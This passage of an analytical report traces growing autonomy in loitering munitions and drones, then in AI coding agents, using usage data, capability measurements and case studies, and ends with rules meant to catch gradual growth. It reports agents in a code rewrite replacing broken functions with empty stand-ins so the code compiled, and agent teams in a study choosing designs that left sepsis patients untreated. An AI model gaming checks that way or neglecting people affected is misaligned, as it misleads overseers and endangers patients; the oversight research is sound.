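| Harop (2009): operator selects targets on video and can abort | IAI | Attack targets that don't transmit (inferred from the design) | As for the Harpy | None |
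| Switchblade 300 (from 2011): follows a marked target and dives | AeroVironment, for a US Army programme | Hit people behind cover without waiting for aircraft | Directive 3000.09 from 2012, but no senior review | A general rule, but no known ruling on this weapon |
| Kargu-2 (2018): recognises vehicles and people | STM | Counter-terrorism and asymmetric warfare | Turkey is outside Additional Protocol I | A company promise of human control, prominent from 2021 |
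| Lancet-3 (2023): target lock | ZALA Aero | Resist jamming | Article 36 | None |
| Molniya (standard by 2025): homes on a marked shape | Volunteers, then state-funded factories | Finish the attack under jamming | Article 36 | None |
| V2U (late 2025): has no radio link and probably selects targets | Unknown | Leave jammers nothing to cut (inferred) | Article 36 | Somebody approved removing the modem |
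| Geran (2023–2026): radio link lets an operator redirect it | Russian producers | Change targets in flight (inferred) | Article 36 | None |
| Ukrainian FPV drones (from 2024): terminal guidance | Private companies | Finish the attack under jamming | Article 36 and tests for the supply catalogue | A ministry rule on verifying targets, of unclear scope |
| Ukrainian middle-strike drones (2026): search an area and select targets | Not public | Strike despite jamming | As for FPV drones | The ministry describes the function, but no order is public |

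Every change had a tactical reason, which since 2023 has usually been jamming. We can infer little from this about whether autonomy grew without anyone deciding that it should, because a minister who had debated human control for a year would also want a weapon that works.

Buyers often received a new function as part of a product they wanted anyway, as with the Switchblade, the Kargu-2 and FPV drones with a built-in module. But the Harpy's customers were paying for a weapon that finds radars by itself, and the Ukrainian units that ordered guidance modules separately knew what they were getting. The V2U and the Geran changed after Russia had begun producing them.

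Some upgrades were too small or cheap to attract a review. Small Wars Journal argues that military institutions set rules for equipment, buy it and maintain it, but never planned for a software update a week later that greatly expands what it can do. That goes too far for the United States, whose directive covers such modifications, but it describes a $70 module on a Ukrainian drone well. It doesn't apply to the Harpy and the Harop, which were complete new designs.

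Definitions that class each step toward autonomy as permitted are found mainly in the United States. The Switchblade avoids senior review because it counts as semi-autonomous. Ukrainian law had no definition of autonomous weapons when CSIS did its interviews, so developers had no legal threshold to stay below. The Harpy, the later V2Us and the middle-strike drones, if they work as described, all count as autonomous under the US definition.

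Because of secrecy, outsiders do not know how crews used the Harop, the Kargu-2 and the V2U, or whether the Pentagon has put any weapon through its senior review. Secrecy is less of a problem with Ukraine's FPV drones because soldiers and manufacturers talk about them freely, but they publish few records that anyone could check.

No weapon clearly has all five features. The Switchblade comes closest, and it belongs to the country with the most explicit policy on autonomy. The shared features therefore can't show whether anyone decided.

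### How practice can set a norm

A norm is a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) criticises earlier research for concentrating on norms that states create by talking to each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) argues that "non-deliberative" practices, the mostly unspoken routines of developing, testing and operating weapons, also create norms, and often do so before "deliberative" practices such as talks between states.

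Suppose an army adopts a weapon that gives its operator five seconds to approve an attack. Other armies buy similar weapons, crews train on them, and nobody objects. When diplomats later ask how much human control is enough, officials can point to what their forces already do. A stricter standard would mean declaring equipment in normal use unacceptable.

Air defence is the best-developed example. According to Bode, designers began automating these systems in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles were too fast for people to handle. A person stayed in charge, at least formally, but the job changed from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Operators had little to do for long periods and then a few seconds to act. SIPRI estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems, so many armed forces have used some version of this arrangement. A conference abstract published by the British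 International Studies Association (BISA, 2021) calls the result an "emerging, silent norm" of human control.

Human approval can mean little under such conditions. In Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft after mistaking it for an anti-radiation missile. Bode and Huelss point out that only the final launch decision required a person, and that the crew lacked the information to doubt the system's output.

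Their evidence has limits. Bode's conclusions about air defence draw on five incidents in which these systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Such cases can show how human control fails, but not how often. Bode and Huelss also list the 2016 Harop attack on a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh as a combat use of a weapon with an autonomous anti-radar mode, although radar homing can't explain an attack on a bus.

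Better evidence comes from a former official who disagrees with much of their outlook. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons don't have. Bode and Huelss would expect this use of existing weapons to argue against a stricter standard. But the US government made the argument openly, so the norm was no longer silent by then.

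Regulation sometimes comes before practice. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) notes that states banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational, but regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war. The ban on chemical weapons shows that states can still prohibit a weapon after using it.

### Function creep and the normalisation of deviance

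"Function creep" is an older term for the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. The US Social Security number, introduced in 1936 to record workers' earnings, became a general way to identify people. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines the term more narrowly, as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore open to dispute.

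Function creep describes the growth in targets quite well. Loitering munitions began as weapons against radars and were later used against vehicles and individual soldiers. If CSIS is right that the Lancet's "Ira" feature comes from civilian software for spotting fires and floods, that is a clear case of function creep. The idea is less useful for terminal guidance. A guidance module changes how much of the attack an FPV drone's pilot controls, but the drone's purpose is still to hit the tank that the pilot chose.

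The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but they found damage after a flight in 1981. They studied it, judged the risk acceptable and continued flying. As more damage appeared, they could point to earlier flights that had returned safely. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had largely followed NASA's procedures while they came to accept more damage.

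Vaughan's normalisation of deviance requires a standard from which people depart. Nobody seems to have set one for how long an FPV pilot must be able to abort an attack, so a module that shortens this time doesn't deviate from anything. The concept fits better where a rule exists, such as a requirement that an operator judge every target the software proposes. The operator may study each target at first but eventually approve them all without doing so. Small Wars Journal describes a similar risk among commanders, who in an intense war might come to see removing people from the loop as a practical necessity and stop waiting for formal approval.

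If Vaughan is right, a departure from the rules will grow during a run of apparently successful missions until an accident exposes it. Drones could make this worse. Shuttle engineers could examine the O-rings in boosters recovered after a flight, but a munition without a data link destroys itself and sends nothing back. If it hits the wrong truck, its crew may count the mission as a success.

Bode and Huelss's account fits the weapon cases best overall because it doesn't require a new purpose or a broken rule. It predicts that states will defend the amount of human involvement their current weapons provide, and that official language will adjust to new equipment. There is already an example of the language adjusting. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command" as the standard for military robots, partly because they think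 "control" restricts what increasingly autonomous robots can do.

The international talks also seem to fit Bode and Huelss's argument. By the middle of the November 2026 Review Conference, 98 states had supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia and the United States, which make and use many of these weapons, resisted. A simpler explanation is that powerful armies dislike limits on any useful weapon, whatever their habits. Ukraine could provide a better test. If it accepted a treaty that prohibited its own middle-strike drones, that would show that established practice is weaker than Bode and Huelss suggest.

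### Did anyone decide?

There are three possible accounts of how autonomy grew. Perhaps nobody decided. Perhaps many people decided small things and nobody decided the whole. Or perhaps the authorities knew what was happening and chose to permit it. Each would leave different evidence:

- If nobody decided, the papers behind each change would discuss range, price and hit rate without mentioning the operator's role.
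- If many people made small decisions, design notes, tenders and unit orders would mention matters such as losing the ability to abort, but no senior official would have considered the changes together.
- If the authorities permitted it, someone with the power to refuse would have written a rule or signed an approval before the function reached soldiers. An occasional refusal would make this more convincing, since a process that approves everything may involve little real choice.

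"Nobody decided" isn't literally true of any of the ten changes. Someone wrote the Molniya's tracking software, and someone took the modem out of the V2U. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that people often make choices about human control at the design stage, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use. Engineers therefore make some of the most important decisions about control, whether or not they think of them that way.

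US policy fits the view that autonomy was permitted deliberately. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, says the text intentionally omits any requirement for a human in the loop. But the public record contains no approval or refusal of a particular weapon under the directive.

Horowitz also recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the original directive prohibited autonomous weapons. The leadership had made a general decision, but some of the people expected to apply it misunderstood it. Their misunderstanding probably slowed the growth of autonomy, whereas the creep account predicts that confusion about the rules would speed it up.

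The evidence suggests that autonomy in Ukraine's FPV drones grew through many small decisions. Companies wrote the software, officials added products to the supply catalogue, commanders bought them, and pilots chose when to switch on the target lock. People at all these levels have spoken to researchers and journalists, mostly about jamming, cost and reliability. If a minister had formally weighed how terminal guidance affects the pilot's ability to abort, some trace of it would probably have surfaced by now.

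The Molniya seems to have a similar history, but the lack of any public mention of an order from the top is much weaker evidence in Russia, where developers give few frank interviews. For the V2U and the Kargu-2, there is too little public evidence to tell whether their autonomy came from many small decisions or from such an order.

Search and strike is harder to attribute to an accumulation of small technical steps. The newsletter writer craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, argues that Ukraine already has the computers and training data, so moving to autonomous attack within a set area is more a matter of doctrine. If so, the move requires both the software and a commander's permission for crews to launch without confirming a target. Someone must have given that permission for the ten drones reportedly sent towards Bakhmut in 2024, although the person's rank is unknown.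 The same must be true of the middle-strike drones, if no operator approves their targets.

If an autonomous weapon results from many small decisions, made by people such as a programmer, a buyer and a commander, an investigator may find that none of them intended the weapon as a whole. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) calls for legal rules that reach beyond individual human intent. But this problem is easy to exaggerate, because whoever launched the drone still chose to launch it and had a duty to consider what it might hit.

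The question of human control over these weapons has been raised internationally. According to Løvold, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the November conference. That refusal was a decision to leave the degree of human control to each state.

### Arguments against the creep claim

Homing missiles have steered themselves for decades. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz points out that a radar-guided missile destroys the radar it finds without supervision, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. He adds that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s. This refutes the claim that terminal guidance is a new loss of human control.

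It is weaker against weapons that search. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why early automatic defences such as the Phalanx drew few objections. They stayed in one place, their users were beside them, and they fired at simple targets such as incoming missiles. A middle-strike drone moves, operates far from its crew and has to recognise vehicles among civilian traffic. It has more in common with a homing missile than with the Phalanx, but it can search for much longer than a homing missile can.

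Another objection is that much of what manufacturers sell as autonomy is only flight correction toward a target that a person has chosen. Bode and Watts note that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human in the loop. In an August 2026 demonstration by the US company Auterion, described in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), an operator marked five groups of pixels on the image of a Cold War tank and pressed a button. Five small drones then flew 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. A person had chosen the tank and every aiming point on it, although the article presents this as a killer drone swarm.

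A person also chooses the target for the Switchblade, the Lancet and most FPV drones. The evidence for machines selecting targets is therefore limited to the Harpy, the later V2Us, the middle-strike drones and a few reported attacks. Flight correction still affects human control when the link fails, because nobody can then abort the attack. But losing the chance to abort in the last 18 seconds matters less than never having chosen the target.

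Autonomy in loitering munitions has not always increased. The Harpy carried out its attack alone, but the Harop brought back an operator, and the Geran later moved in the same direction. Neither case shows that someone decided in favour of human control. The Harop probably needed an operator because software couldn't recognise its new targets, and the Geran gained one once Russia could keep a radio link working. If those explanations are right, people gained control for the same kind of practical reason that led them to give it up elsewhere, and they could lose it again when the equipment improves.

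Ukraine and the United States openly promote autonomy, which is stronger evidence against the claim that it crept in unnoticed. UNITED24 Media describes Ukraine as pushing battlefield AI to counter Russia, and President Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment. As early as October 2022, Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel quoted by Bode and Watts, said that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". Honchar may have meant flights along programmed routes, since Ukraine's guidance modules came later, but he was not trying to hide the trend.

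The word "creep" is misleading for recent years in both countries if it implies that leaders don't know autonomy is growing. It still fits in a narrower sense, because a leader can support more autonomy in general without ever deciding which targets software may choose, for how long, or who may switch the function on. Ukraine's verification rule is an attempt to decide these questions, but its published wording is unclear about which drones it covers.

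The best-known cases may also be unrepresentative. Journalists wrote about the Kargu-2 and the Bakhmut test because a machine might have chosen its own victims. An ordinary drone strike on a truck marked by a pilot would probably not have drawn the same coverage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia deaths as established killings by autonomous machines, but the Bakhmut account depends on one drone maker, and Small Wars Journal calls that attack a one-off test. Experts cited in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) say the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia was experimental. The Swedish drone in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) was also on a test, and it depended on a map that a person had drawn.

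There is no full answer to this yet, because there is no public count of how many drones select their own targets or how often crews let them. The error could also be in the opposite direction, since an autonomous strike that destroys the right vehicle in an empty field may never become news. Researchers could do better by randomly sampling products from Ukraine's military supply catalogue, which includes products that never appeared in a news story, and asking what each software version changed for the operator.

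## How AI agents came to work with less supervision

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, rather than only answering questions. Companies that run agents record how closely people supervise them, and some publish summaries, so the evidence on supervision is much better for agents than for drones. Programmers were the first to use agents widely. Many of them have since stopped approving each action, and some run several agents at once.

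### One task from request to result

A programmer might ask a coding agent to find out why a website rejects correct passwords. The model plans which files to look at, then requests an action, such as opening a file, editing a line or running a test. A surrounding program, usually called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result, which might be an error message. The model reads the result and requests the next action. This cycle may repeat dozens of times before the agent finishes, asks a question or stops without an answer.

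The harness can pause before any action and ask a person for approval, and a permission setting determines which actions the agent may take without asking. A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, or check the finished work. Approving an action in advance resembles confirming a loitering munition's target, and interrupting the agent resembles calling off the munition's dive. Unlike a strike, however, a bad code edit can usually be undone.

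### Six steps from suggested text to teams of agents

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021. It suggested the next few lines of code, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. Coding agents that could act on their own became common products in 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code that February, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

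Within about two months of the preview, Claude Code users could choose to always allow a given kind of action. They could also start the agent with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which turned off all requests for approval.

The table applies the report's test to each step, except for the question about rules, which has much the same answer throughout.

| Step | What the person still does | Who makes the change | Main reason | Did anyone decide about human control? |
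|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested text (2021) | Accepts or rejects each suggestion | GitHub | Faster coding | The question hardly arose |
| Approval of each action (early 2025) | Confirms edits and commands | Anthropic, as the default | Let the agent act under supervision (inferred) | Yes, the company did for new users |
| Approval of a class of actions (by April 2025) | Decides once for each class | The user | Fewer interruptions | Yes, the user did for that class |
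| Automatic approval (by April 2025) | Watches, interrupts or checks the result | The user | Approving every step of a long task is impractical | Yes, the user did for that session |
| Long unattended runs (growing from late 2025) | Answers questions and checks the result | Users and companies together | Bigger tasks and growing trust | No single decision |
| Teams of agents (common by 2026) | Assigns the work and watches overall progress | Companies supply the tools, users set up the teams | Speed | Only if someone considers the team as a whole |

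Agents don't have to pass anything like an Article 36 review before they gain a new permission. Apart from company safety frameworks and the few laws that cover advanced models, the main limits are the permission setting and whatever the user's employer requires.

The most permissive setting, automatic approval, was available almost as soon as the agents were, so the later growth in autonomy came largely from how people used the products. The setting resembles a latent capability in a munition, since it was available before most people used it. However, Anthropic documented it and gave it a name that warns the user, which is much more than STM did for the Kargu-2.

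### What users allow

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Starting figure | Later or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
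| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% for users with about 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with around 10 sessions | About 9% for experienced users |
| Interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, far less than the longest turns, and its length hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

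The increase before then was smooth, whereas better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release. Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

The approval figures may overstate how much individual users changed. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start, and more cautious users never reached 750 sessions.

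Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. A cautious supervisor might want the opposite, but approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Across all tasks, 73% of actions seemed to have a human in the loop "in some way", a looser standard than requiring a person to approve each one. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic had Claude classify the actions, and it sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when none was involved. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

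Newer figures measure how much people use agents more than how closely they supervise them. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June, and that about a fifth of them were knowledge workers other than developers.

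*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's usage data by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, provides the best evidence on running several agents at once. It found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This increase is in requests, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks the agents finished.

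A user running three agents has less time to watch each one, much like the operator who is supposed to control ten Warmates. By September, OpenAI's researchers were using agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### How long a task an agent can finish

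The best-known measure of what agents can do without help is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by paying people to do them, and then runs the agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

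METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon is therefore different from how long an agent works unattended. An agent with a five-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person five, or fail at it after ten minutes.

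Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12, although the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports both figures. In January, shortly before joining METR, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

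METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that length has doubled three times since Opus 4.5, though the newer models were tested on a different set of tasks.

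These are mainly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. In the November tests, METR also asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use in their research. According to Faisal, none of the evaluations was good enough to use, although Opus 5.5's came close.

Horizons also look much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google at the same 80% success rate. The real-world horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher. A likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which real assignments often lack.

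OpenAI's data still show rapid improvement. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. But even in October, most attempts at either length failed or needed human help, so the agents could not yet take over such work without someone checking the results.

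### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, one engineer used about 64 agents at a time to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how the agents translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reason to present Claude favourably, but he also reports a good deal that went wrong.

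Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, had agents write them down, and tried the rules on three files. He then ran four groups of 16 agents. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and another made corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

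At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, and the final change added just over a million lines. To read all of it in 11 days, someone working ten hours a day would have had to read 153 lines a minute. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he also relied on checking that the reviewing agents caught real errors. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting each line.

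The first fault appeared about two minutes into the full run, when agents sharing the same files began using commands that can hide or discard one another's unfinished work. Sumner stopped this by banning the commands. Later, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem ended within hours.

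Some of Bun's tests used so much memory and disk space that Sumner set technical limits on what they could use, wanting "stronger isolation than 'please'". The machine still crashed several times.

The first full translation took about two days and didn't compile, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing errors. Sumner added the new version to Bun's main code only after he had checked that the tests were really running and it had passed the entire existing test suite on all six platforms. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

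A person therefore still made the most important decision, whether to accept the result, although nobody could have approved every action. The project was unusually well suited to this kind of supervision because the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests made more than a million checks. Supervising 64 agents would be much harder if they were writing something new, with no earlier version to compare it with.

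### When nobody on the team is responsible for safety

Teams of agents can also make less safe choices than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

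The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That comes to an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients, before counting any spending on the others. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and the researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

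With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less with the other two models. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. A safe result from one agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how another team will behave.

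The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the harm if they did notice it. They mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is often what a user wants, but this meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

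Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. These are the sepsis results across all five models:

| Arrangement | Safety score compared with an ordinary team | Difference left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points higher | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points higher, but within statistical noise | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points higher | 6 points |
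| Team with a written safety document | 15 points higher | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points higher | 12 points |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, in charge of the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. This worked well with three of the five models but unevenly with the other two. Adding a safety document written by the manager made the results more reliable. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

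Sumner's reviewing agents succeeded at a different kind of task. They could compare each file with an original and look for definite errors, whereas the code in the sepsis task could work perfectly and still sacrifice too many patients to save money.

The explanation is less certain than the size of the gap. It depends on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model. The researchers tested only Claude models, and they chose tasks where earlier work had already found a gap. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, although people might reasonably disagree about how much to spend on catching more cases.

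The study is still relevant to permission settings. A user who approved each programmer's actions would mostly see sensible edits to one part of the program, and could miss that no agent had tested the whole program.

### Supervising less, or differently?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents. They approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, in about one turn in 11, compared with one in 20 for new users. In its view, new users check every action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises governments against requiring approval of every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

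The advice is partly right, though it also suits the company's business, since the company sells the agents. Someone who has to click "yes" two hundred times will probably read few of the requests carefully, much like the soldier who confirms twenty targets a minute. They may notice more if they watch for trouble instead.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. It reports automatic approvals and interruptions separately, so some of the extra interruptions could come from experienced users who still approve each action. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

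Interrupting also works only if the person notices in time. Sumner was watching closely, but the agents ran the harmful commands before he banned them. Little was lost, because his project had barely begun. An agent that deletes a customer database or sends a thousand emails could do lasting damage in the same two minutes.

Agents also pause on their own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and more often than users interrupt it. These pauses can catch problems that a distracted user would miss, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

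The idea of autonomy creep fits permission settings poorly. A Ukrainian commander can buy a guidance module to improve the hit rate without thinking about human control, whereas someone who turns on automatic approval is explicitly deciding to reduce it. Anthropic also deliberately made manual approval the default. But the user may not be the right person to decide, because an employee can turn off approval requests to save time even if the employer would be responsible for the damage.

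The longer runs and larger teams are better described as creep. Anthropic describes the autonomy of agents in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", so no one person sets it. A user who allowed automatic approval for 20-minute tasks in 2025 could leave the same setting on for much longer tasks a year later, without anyone asking whether it was still appropriate. Anthropic also found that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, so unattended runs could get longer even without a better model or a new permission.

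## Rules that could catch gradual growth in what AI agents may do

A coding agent can work alone for 30 minutes before it has to check in with a person. Its developer then releases ten updates, each lengthening that time by 20%. The developer reviews the agent's safety only when a single update adds more than 50%, so none of the ten leads to a review. Yet after the tenth, the agent can work alone for just over three hours, about 6.2 times as long as at the start.

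The company would do better to compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed, and to hold a new review once the time has at least doubled. It would then hold one at the fourth update and another at the eighth:

| Version | Longest unattended run | Multiple of the last fully reviewed version | Review if one update adds over 50%? | Review at a doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 minutes | 1.00 | – | – |
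| Update 3 | 52 minutes | 1.73 | No | No |
| Update 4 | 62 minutes | 2.07 | No | Yes |
| Update 8 | 129 minutes | 2.07 | No | Yes |
| Update 10 | 186 minutes | 1.44 | No | No |

Two reviews for ten updates is a fairly light burden, but the company mustn't count a brief check as a full review. If it did so at every third update, the comparison would restart from 1 each time and never reach 2.

A rule about run time alone also misses other kinds of growth. A user who goes from three agents working 30 minutes each to five agents working 52 minutes each has doubled neither the run time nor the number of agents, but the total unattended work has nearly tripled, from 90 to 260 agent-minutes.

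Anthropic's usage data suggest that runs can also get longer without any update, so a developer has to measure what users do with the permissions they already have.

Several existing or proposed rules could catch part of this growth:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who acts | How growth can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold in a company's safety framework | A model reaches a listed ability | The developer | The developer redefines the threshold or judges the model to be just below it |
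| "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act | An unplanned change to a high-risk system's compliance or purpose | The provider | The system isn't classed as high-risk |
| Pre-approved change plan | A change outside the plan | The manufacturer, then the regulator | The plan is so broad that it covers almost anything |
| Limit on run time, scope, spending or irreversible actions | The agent reaches the limit | Software stops the agent, and a person decides what happens next | The work continues in a new run or through other agents |
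| Incident reporting | Harm or a near miss | The developer or user reports it | Nothing has gone wrong yet, or nobody noticed |
| Named owner | The owner's own judgement | One person with authority to refuse | The owner is too busy or has reason to approve |
| Expiring permission | A date passes | Whoever granted the permission | Renewal becomes automatic |

### Capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's own policy on severe risks. The developer specifies in advance which capabilities would be intolerably dangerous without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework in 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

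In principle, small steps can't get around a fixed threshold, because a model that reaches it through ten modest improvements has still reached it. But it can be hard to tell when a model has done so. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced this threshold with a higher one.

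Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, models cross the new threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

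The February rewrite also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because that would require burdensome safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer the change to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A harsher commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the rewrite broke promises people had based important decisions on.

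In November 2026 Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It evidently didn't need the old commitment to do this, but a voluntary pause gives outsiders no way to require another.

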